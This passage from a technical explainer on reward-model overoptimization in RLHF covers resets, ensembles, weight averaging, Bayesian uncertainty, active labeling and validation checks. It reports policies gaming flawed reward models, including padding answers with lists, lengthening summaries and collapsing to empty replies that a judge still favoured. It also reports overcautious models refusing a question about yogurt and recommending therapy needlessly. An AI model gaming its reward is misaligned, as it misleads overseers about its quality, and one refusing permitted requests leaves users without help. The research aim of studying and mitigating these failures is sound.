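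Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the method on translation, on film reviews written by GPT-2, and on technical questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In all three, it earned more reward than the comparison methods for the same amount of drift from the initial model. On the technical questions, it also helped the model keep other abilities that RLHF can degrade.

The reward can still be wrong even when the trade-off between reward and drift improves. Elastic Reset leaves the reward model unchanged, so it overrates the same responses after each reset. Frequent resets may stop the policy before it reaches overrated responses that take a long run to find, but the policy can return to those close to the initial model in every cycle.

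## Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Resetting a policy does not correct the reward model it trains against. Developers can reduce some of the reward model's errors without buying more labels by training an ensemble, or group, of reward models on the labels they already have and combining their scores.

Small scoring errors grow when a policy selects for high scores. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. Scores are right on average, but the highest is about 2.5 points too high. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts this excess to 1.1 points. If half the variance of each model's error comes from an error they all share, the highest average score is still 1.9 points too high, and adding more models cannot reduce this below about 1.8.

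Independent errors also make the models disagree, so a wide spread of scores is a sign that some of them are wrong. Pessimistic scoring therefore gives lower scores to responses on which the models disagree.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for language models. Mean optimization averages the scores. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty from the mean, equal to a coefficient λ times the variance of the scores. The rules can disagree even about two responses:

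| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Reward model 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Reward model 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean | **3.0** | 2.4 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | **2.3** |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | **2.8** | 2.4 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | **2.4** |

A has the higher mean score, although two of the three models score B higher. B has the higher minimum score. With the variance penalty, A ranks higher until λ reaches about 0.3, after which B does.

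The variance penalty can lower the combined score when one model's score rises. If model 1 gave A a score of 8 instead of 5, the mean would rise to 4 but the variance would rise from 2 to 8, so at λ = 0.5 the combined score would fall from 2 to 0. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Extra passes tend to stretch a reward model's scores, so a λ that works after one pass may be too strict after three.

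The minimum and the variance penalty also need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If model 2 added ten points to every score, its predictions would stay the same, but its score would never be the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each labeled pair, which pulls all the models' scores toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, calls this step crucial and says developers often overlook it.

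### How REDQ made high replay ratios work

Deep RL researchers had already used ensembles to reuse experience more heavily. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduced REDQ, which runs SAC with ten critics and 20 updates per step. For each update, REDQ picks two critics i and j at random and computes

target = r + γ · min[Q_i(s', a'), Q_j(s', a')],

leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions. All ten critics train toward this target on the same batch of transitions, so they differ only because they started from different random weights. The actor learns from the average of all ten.

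Scoring each action by the minimum of several critics' estimates offsets the tendency to select overestimates. Suppose five actions are equally good, and each critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. With one critic, the highest of the five estimates is 1.16 points too high on average. Using the lower of two critics' estimates for each action reduces this error to 0.38 points. With three critics the error is close to zero, and with four the highest score is 0.24 points too low.

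In this simplified setting, Chen and colleagues prove that the average error depends on the number of critics used in the minimum, not on the total number. Additional critics make the ensemble's average estimate less noisy. REDQ can therefore keep ten critics for stability without taking the minimum over all ten, which would make the targets far too low.

SAC already takes the minimum of two critics, but at 20 updates per step it did poorly on the hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid. Its errors varied widely between actions, which matters because an error that is the same for every action does not change which action looks best. Averaging an ensemble without the minimum made the errors more even and worked better than SAC on those two tasks, but REDQ learned faster than either. Across four tasks, REDQ's returns averaged 1.4 times those of the world-model method MBPO halfway through training and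 1.1 times at the end.

REDQ's ten critics take a lot of computation. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) replaced them with two critics that use dropout and layer normalization. Because dropout switches off different units each time, one network can stand in for many slightly different ones. Their method, DroQ, learned from about as little experience as REDQ but took 0.93 to 0.99 seconds per training loop instead of 2.3 to 2.4. Layer normalization prevented value divergence in Bu and colleagues' runs, so DroQ's stability may not come only from dropout.

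REDQ's success does not carry over directly to reward models. In a critic, a pessimistic target stops errors from growing through bootstrapping. Reward models are not trained by bootstrapping, so pessimism can only keep a policy from exploiting errors already in the reward model.

### Reward models with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. All five trained on the same 46,000 labels with the same settings, and differed only in the order of the labels and the random starting weights of the output layer. Each model made five passes over the labels, so the ensemble as a whole used every label 25 times. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

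In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when 25% of them were flipped. With flipped labels, the mean still led to some overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. But the final responses from all three methods were about equally good. With flipped labels, they beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Pessimism therefore added very little to the gain from using several models in this test.

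Pessimism mattered more with PPO, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. The table gives win rates against policies optimized with single reward models, again with 25% of labels flipped and with λ = 0.5.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
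| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The PPO figures vary by three to four points depending on which single reward model is used for comparison, but the variance penalty performs best at both sizes. With the smallest reward models, averaging barely helped under PPO.

Neither pessimistic rule fully prevented overoptimization under PPO without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing gold reward, and performance did not decline even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

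The models' disagreement during PPO supports the idea that policies exploit individual members of the ensemble. With flipped labels, the variance of the scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized the mean score, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean apparently moved toward responses that some members overrated.

An ensemble of four reward models worked about as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. Choosing the most reliable member in advance would have been difficult, because in the runs with clean labels, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

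All five members trained on the same flipped labels, so an ensemble can help even when its members learn from the same errors, as long as they generalize from those errors differently. But random flips are easier to handle than consistent human bias.

### Mistakes that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare "finetune ensembles", whose members share a pretrained network, with "pretrain ensembles", whose members were each pretrained separately.

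The reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out labels, but they differed much more when picking the best of 64 summaries. Two of the largest models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% if they did not.

Models with shared pretraining also missed many of each other's errors. On average, the largest reward models scored their own top-choice summaries 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore missed more than half of the 0.53-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores. At the two smaller sizes, they missed over 70% of the corresponding gap.

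The next table shows how often responses chosen by the largest reward models beat the starting policy's responses, according to an even larger reward model.

| Reward used | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
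| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining of ensemble members helped more than pessimistic scoring did. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only with the smallest summarization models. The evaluator had trained on the same human labels as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, also showed that ensembles helped, but it showed more overoptimization in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

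Even pretrain ensembles could not make up for a weak KL penalty. With the smallest summarization reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.37 to −0.82 for pretrain ensembles using the mean.

Some errors appeared in every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against a pretrain ensemble, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of the labeled answers contained lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models had probably generalized in the same wrong direction. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred ones that were only slightly longer. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, because summaries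 with fewer claims contain fewer errors.

Ensembles are usually good at showing uncertainty about close comparisons, but they are less good at it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Strong optimization moves the policy into those regions. Coste and colleagues' simulation could miss this failure because the gold model may also overrate long answers, in which case longer answers would count as an improvement.

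A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues describes both results. Suppose developers draw n reward models independently from the same training process, and the policy optimally maximizes their average score under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the average model is unbiased, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the gold reward. If it overrates long answers, adding members only makes the policy favor long answers more consistently.

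The number of models needed can't be determined from the rate alone, because the gap also depends on a constant. The only general limit given for that constant is e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible score and β is the KL coefficient. With R = 3 and β = 0.5, the limit is about 330,000, which is too large for the theorem to justify any particular ensemble size.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

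An ensemble of five reward models needs five times as much compute per reward query as a single model, so the 800,000 queries in the earlier example project would become 4 million. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the reward models' weights into one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

Averaging the reward models' weights works because the models all start from the same pretrained network and stay close enough that networks with weights between theirs are accurate too. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Ramé and colleagues vary the learning rate, the dropout rate and the order of the labels between runs, and start the runs from different checkpoints of the model they had fine-tuned on example answers.

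They argue that averaging weights reduces the memorization of wrong labels, whereas averaging scores preserves it. Suppose each unit in a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and its output by another, so two weights of 2 add 4 points to a score. Two reward models memorize the same wrong label, but each uses a different unit. Both overrate the response by 4 points, and so does their average score. Averaging the weights leaves each unit with two weights of 1, so the two units add only 2 points in total. With ten models and ten different units, the error would shrink to 0.4. A general pattern that all the models learned through the same unit would keep its full 4 points.

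This argument applies directly to label reuse, since repeated passes encourage memorization. But it holds only if the runs store the same mistake in different weights. If labelers consistently favor flattery, the networks may all learn that preference through the same features, and averaging will preserve it.

In summarization experiments, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time on an automated preference measure. Averaging more models delayed the decline in quality during reinforcement learning. Averaging checkpoints from one reward model's training run worked less well, because early checkpoints were inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

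WARM averages the weights of reward models, which requires them to share pretraining, whereas pretrain ensembles combine models that were pretrained separately. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, shared pretraining hid many errors because the models tended to make the same ones. Wolf and colleagues averaged the weights of models from different rounds of labeling, so their models also differed in the labels they had trained on.

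### Bayesian reward models

Newer methods are meant to estimate uncertainty without training many full networks. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), dropout, and a Bayesian output layer. The Bayesian layer places a probability distribution over its weights and estimates how much the labels narrow that distribution.

With only one feature and a starting variance of 1, the layer's uncertainty about a response is

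u = |z| / √(1 + S).

Here z is the strength of the feature in the response, and S is the sum, over all labeled pairs, of the squared difference in that feature between the two responses. If 1,000 pairs each differ by one unit in formality, a response with one unit of formality has an uncertainty of 0.03. If no pair differs in its use of lists, a response with one unit of that feature still has an uncertainty of 1. This approach can flag unfamiliar responses even when the members of an ensemble would agree about them.

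The formula does not account for wrong labels, and it assumes that each label is separate evidence. Counting every label five times because training made five passes would reduce the first uncertainty from 0.03 to 0.014 without any new judgments. The language model that computes the features can also give similar features to responses that differ.

No method performed best in all of *RewardUQ*'s tests on fixed pairs of responses. The network's size and starting weights mattered most, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. But ensemble members that start from the same reward model may all share its mistakes, and the study trained no policies that could have exposed this. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a similar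 output layer to choose which comparisons to ask people for.

Developers who want pessimistic rewards have to add the pessimism deliberately, because estimating uncertainty does not by itself produce it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that a standard Bayesian treatment makes scores optimistic instead. This treatment interprets e^(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response is optimal, and averages that probability over the possible rewards. The resulting score is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β). At β = 1, response A from the first table gets 4.0, one point above its mean, while B stays at 2.4.

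Other recent methods are designed to remove the bias itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a few non-negative factors, which should leave less room for incidental cues such as length and style. They report substantially less overoptimization. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations given at test time, which could add information missing from the original labels.

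### Which errors disagreement can reveal

An ensemble can detect errors that depend on chance factors, such as the starting weights, the order of the labels or the presence of one unusual label. The differences between its members determine which of these errors it detects.

In Zhu and colleagues' bandit example, a single mistaken label gives arm 3 an infinite score. Five score tables trained on all the labels would agree completely, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Resampling the labels for each member of the ensemble could expose it. If each member trains on a sample drawn with replacement and as large as the dataset, it has a 37% chance of missing any given label. With five members, there is a 90% chance that at least one misses the mistaken label. That member leaves arm 3 at its starting score, so the minimum score across the ensemble no longer favors arm 3.

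A drawback of resampling is that each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct labels. Christiano and colleagues resampled their labels, while Coste and colleagues gave every member the full set because training on less data raised the validation loss. Resampling is most useful against errors that come from a few labels. If labelers favored long answers in thousands of pairs, every resample would contain most of those pairs and every member would learn the bias.

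Errors from shared pretraining are also hard to detect. Pretraining each member separately reveals more of them but takes much more compute, and it did not prevent the lists or the overlong summaries. These experiments also don't show whether an ensemble would make additional passes over the labels safe, because none of them varied the number of passes. If extra passes teach every member the same shortcut, their scores will become more extreme without revealing the mistake. Detecting the mistake would require new labels on the responses the policy has learned to write.

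## New labels during training, and corrections to old ones

A policy that exploits a flaw in its reward model also writes the responses that would expose the flaw if people labeled them. The reference policy writes the odd type of response from the first section once in 10,000 times, so only about four of 20,000 labeled pairs from that policy contain one. Once the policy being trained writes this type half the time, about 32 of its next 64 pairs will compare an odd response with an ordinary one. Developers with a limited labeling budget therefore have a reason to save some of it for later in training.

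### Four ways to spend a labeling budget

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can save in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They replaced human labelers with a reward model that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They sampled each label from this reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities. The 200,000 training prompts came in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

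*Offline* RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the starting policy, then trains the reward model, then the policy. *Periodic* RLHF works in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Each round collects labels on responses from the latest policy, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their original weights, using all the labels so far. *Online* RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch. *Information-directed exploration* does the same but also chooses which responses to compare.

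| Method | Source of the labeled responses | Reward model updates per label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | 1 |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | 1 in each new reward model, so up to 8 for the oldest labels |
| Online | Current policy | 1 |
| Information-directed | Current policy, most informative pair | 1, plus 1 for each of 100 small added networks |

No network trains on a label more than once, so repeated passes cannot explain differences between the methods. The experiment doesn't show whether a second pass would have helped or hurt.

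The online methods use the reward model more during policy training. Offline RLHF scores two responses per label, while online RLHF scores 32. It draws 16 responses to each labeled prompt and 16 more to a prompt without a label, then trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Some of online RLHF's advantage may come from this extra policy training rather than from the timing of the labels. Asghari and colleagues tuned each method separately and used offline RLHF's best checkpoint, but they did not test offline RLHF with as many reward queries as online RLHF.

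They also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF.

### A small constant that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but produced worse policies than Asghari and colleagues got with a different fix.

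For two responses A and B, their method changes the log-probability of A in proportion to

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε,

where P comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge. The method then does the same for B. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning and ε is zero, A gets a signal of +0.20 and B gets −0.20. With ε = 0.01, the signals become +0.21 and −0.19. This slight tilt toward raising probabilities was enough to keep performance from collapsing, without a lower learning rate.

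Asghari and colleagues do not explain why it works. One possibility is that making a bad response less likely can shift its probability to any other response, including nonsense, much as DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody judged. The policy samples each token of a training response from its five most probable options, so making all these responses slightly more likely favors plausible tokens over the thousands of unlikely ones.

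The nudge changes only the policy's update rule. The reward model still trains on each label once, in the same way, so overfitting to reused labels is an unlikely cause of the collapse.

### Labeling the pair that divides the heads

Information-directed exploration estimates where the reward model is uncertain. A reward model's head is the small network that turns the language model's last hidden state into a score. Asghari and colleagues add 100 more heads, which increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each one sums the outputs of two small networks, one trained on the labels and one fixed at its random starting weights. The fixed networks make the heads produce different scores wherever the labels don't yet determine the score. Training these heads leaves the shared language model unchanged.

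The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that one response in a pair will win, and the method requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. If all 100 heads predict 50%, the variance is zero and a label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and either label will contradict half of the heads.

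One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would use some labels on pairs like the first. When an ensemble is used to protect the reward, disagreement lowers the score, but here it leads to a new label that can correct the score.

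### 20,000 labels against 200,000

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts.

They also project a thousandfold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

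win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves. One million labels is five times the number of training prompts they had, and one billion is 5,000 times that number. Together, the measured and projected savings imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the projected saving would shrink from a thousandfold to about 230-fold.

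The most serious objection is that the same simulator provides both the training labels and the evaluation. New labels bring the reward model closer to the simulator, so they cannot correct the simulator's errors in predicting human preferences. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn those errors faster, and both will raise the win rate.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a severe failure of this kind in a smaller experiment. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with online DPO, using a safety-oriented reward model as both labeler and judge. After 300 steps, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty. After 500 steps, all 16 were, yet the judge rated the trained model above the starting one more than 70% of the time. The judge may have rewarded empty responses because they are harmless.

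The Gemini-based simulator is much stronger, and Asghari and colleagues show their policy solving an arithmetic problem that the offline policy gets wrong. A failure as crude as empty answers is therefore unlikely, but they report no human ratings or separate benchmarks that could reveal subtler failures. The tenfold saving is good evidence that fresh, well-chosen labels help a policy learn a fixed set of preferences, but weaker evidence of how many human labels the method would save.

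Human labelers would also slow the process down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, with an update after each. Simulated labels are immediate, but with weekly deliveries from a commercial supplier, 313 rounds would take six years. A developer would need much larger batches or labelers working around the clock. Periodic RLHF fits existing contracts better, since it needs only eight rounds for 200,000 labels. It also did much better than offline RLHF, though it has to train a new reward model and policy each round.

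### When choosing pairs saves labels

Choosing the most uncertain pair does not always help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and tested rules for picking two answers to label. Another language model labeled the pairs. The study then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each set of pairs. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on one for the reward model.

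| Pair chosen for each prompt | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The pair that could plausibly have the largest quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Answers from a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the larger one always the winner | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Seeking out response pairs with large quality gaps greatly reduced the number of labels needed for DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset.

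The last row of the table makes the DPO result less impressive as a saving in human feedback. The pairs in that row needed no labels, yet they produced the best DPO policy and by far the worst reward model. Much of DPO's gain from large quality gaps may therefore have come from imitating the strongest of the 30 models rather than from information about preferences.

That would also help explain why Oh and colleagues found little benefit when the policy wrote all the responses itself. Their selection rule chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in implied reward. Across several models and judges, the rule did not consistently raise win rates above those from random choice, and it lengthened each cycle of labeling and training from 9 seconds to 181. With GPT-5-mini as labeler and judge, it did worse than random choice. A 1.7-billion-parameter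 model trained on random pairs from a harmlessness dataset won 85% of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 66% for selected pairs.

Selection did prevent some collapses. In the harmlessness runs with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two of the judges, average benchmark accuracy fell with random pairs, by about 10 points for one judge and 12 for the other, but hardly changed with selected pairs. Each average covers three runs with enormously varied results, so a few collapsed runs probably account for the difference.

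*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method that requests labels for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated score gap from the margin of error, then requests a label for the pair with the largest result. If one pair has a gap of 3 ± 2 and another has a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5, the method chooses the second, because the first already has a clear winner. In a theoretical example with d independent directions to learn, one of which has a small true gap ε, a standard method needs on the order of d/ε² labels and this one needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

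On Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method predicted held-out labels better than random selection and four other rules. They trained only a linear output layer on a frozen language model, and they do not report how many labels the method saved. Accuracy on held-out labels may also be the wrong target when the reward model is used to train a policy. The policy loses little reward if the reward model misranks two nearly equal responses, but the pair with a gap of 3 ± 2 could contain a two-point overestimate that the policy could exploit.

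*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which mainly uses simulated labels in control tasks, warns that crowdsourced labels may reflect several sets of preferences that its algorithms cannot capture. Choosing different pairs to label cannot solve this problem, because one score cannot fit people who want different things.

### Reweighting the old labels

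Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without collecting new labels. They target the error that remains in a network of limited capacity after the policy has moved, even with unlimited labels from the reference policy. Statisticians call an estimate with this kind of error *inconsistent*.

Their correction, importance weighting, assumes that a person's choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. Only the frequency of each pair changes as the policy moves. They therefore multiply the loss on each old label by

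weight = [π(w | x) · π(l | x)] / [π_ref(w | x) · π_ref(l | x)],

where π is the current policy and w and l are the winner and loser. The average weighted loss on the old pairs then equals, in expectation, the average loss on pairs from the current policy. Both probabilities are easy to compute, provided that developers know which policy wrote the responses and still have it.

The drawback is that a few labels can dominate. Suppose the reference policy writes short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and training reverses these shares. A pair of short answers gets a weight of 1/81, a mixed pair gets 1, and a pair of long answers gets 81. Among 20,000 labels, only about 200 compare two long answers, but these carry 81% of the total weight. The estimate becomes about as noisy as one from 300 equally weighted labels. A mistaken label with a weight of 81 also affects the reward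 model as much as 81 labels with a weight of 1, so the correction can increase the risk of memorizing mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Weights for real text would be far more extreme. If every token in two 300-token responses became just 1% more probable, the pair's weight would be about 390. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore use a formula that keeps each weight below about 10, then raise the result to the power 0.001. No weight can exceed 1.003 after this, and a pair that has become a million times less probable still gets a weight of 0.99.

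They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses generated during policy training. Each time, they also reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the reference answers in each dataset.

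| Policy | Task | Standard RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds and the others use one. The method took about 19% more time than standard RLHF in the summarization runs with the smallest model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, the method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

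However, the importance weights probably don't account for most of the gain. In a single-seed comparison, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference alone thus accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the usual KL penalty instead did not match the full method.

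With weights so close to 1, the retrained reward models may have helped mainly because they were new. Even when trained on the same labels, a new network may not share the accidental errors that the policy has learned to exploit in the old one. The comparison does not include a retraining run with every weight set to exactly 1, which would test this. In another single-seed test, raising the power to between 0.003 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.3%, with no sign that stronger weighting worked better than the 0.001 setting.

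*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes another correction, giving the reward model access to the policy's changing hidden states. It reports significant gains with little extra computation.

Reweighting can help only if the old labels already cover the kinds of responses the policy now writes. Of the 20,000 labeled pairs in the opening example, about four include the odd type of response, and almost certainly none compares two odd responses. If the policy writes only odd responses, the correct weights would fall almost entirely on pairs missing from the dataset, so the developer has to buy new labels.

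## Held-out labels and the decision to stop

A developer who buys new labels can keep some out of training and use them to check whether a reward model has begun to overfit or a policy has begun to exploit it. Developers can measure the reward model's loss on the held-out labels, score the policy with a second reward model trained on separate labels, or ask people to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training.

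### Validation loss

The check that takes the fewest resources is validation loss, the reward model's loss on labels it never trains on. A developer computes it after every pass, or several times within a pass, and keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss. This catches harmful memorization, as well as exaggerated gaps between scores that accuracy wouldn't reveal.

To measure how well a reward model agrees with people, the developer should use held-out labels that come from people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, so it also reports results on an internal held-out set. Agreement with human judgment ranged from 71.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 81.2% for one with 8 billion.

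Good results on held-out pairs do not guarantee a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, compares benchmark scores with the results of PPO training. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, so benchmark scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts.

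A more serious limitation is that held-out labels usually cover responses from an old policy. They would probably cover none of the overrated responses from the first section's example, so the validation loss would stay the same even if the new policy produced only responses like these.

The final reward model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had trained on responses from several stages of the project, and its accuracy varied with their source. On held-out labels, it was 74% accurate for responses from early models, 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% for responses from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the newer responses being better and therefore harder to tell apart. Policy training may also have favored responses that reward models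 misjudge, and these accuracies do not separate the two causes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures reward model accuracy separately on responses from a dataset and on responses from the policy about to be trained. Accuracy on the policy's own responses is a better test of the reward model at the start of training, but those responses change as the policy trains.

### A second reward model

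A second reward model can score the policy's current outputs. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one, the train model, and tracked scores from the other, the test model. The two models' scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the train model's scores were higher.

The two models' scores have no common zero point, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This does not correct for differences in spread. If extra training passes had stretched one model's scores, the curves would separate even if both models ranked every response identically.

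A peak in the test score is a better signal to stop than a gap between the train and test curves, which is not a reason to stop on its own. If the two models' errors are independent noise, the test score can keep rising, but more slowly than the train score, much like the gold reward in the simplest case that Gao and colleagues analyzed.

Bai and colleagues describe the divergence as overfitting, while Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same graph to illustrate overoptimization. Both descriptions are reasonable. The gap shows how far the policy has exploited errors that depend on which labels the train model was trained on. It does not show errors that both models learned from their halves of the data, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail in the same ways.

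A more independent scorer can catch some of these shared errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Bai and colleagues collected, and rescored the policies with reward models never used in training. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them. A test model trained on the other half of the same labels might well have rewarded them too.

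Bai and colleagues had found a related problem without held-out labels, by comparing the scores of the policy's responses with those of the labeled responses. The policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores had reached the upper end, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Earlier policies had given the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

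Splitting the labels also weakens the reward model used for training. At the rate measured in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, training the reward model on half the labels would lower its accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could use the split to find a good stopping point and then train a final reward model on all the labels, but the best stopping point might be different with the final model.

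### New comparisons from people

Human comparisons of policy checkpoints test the responses the policy actually produces, without relying on a reward model. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with pairs of checkpoints and choose the better response at each step. The checkpoints improved significantly over training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

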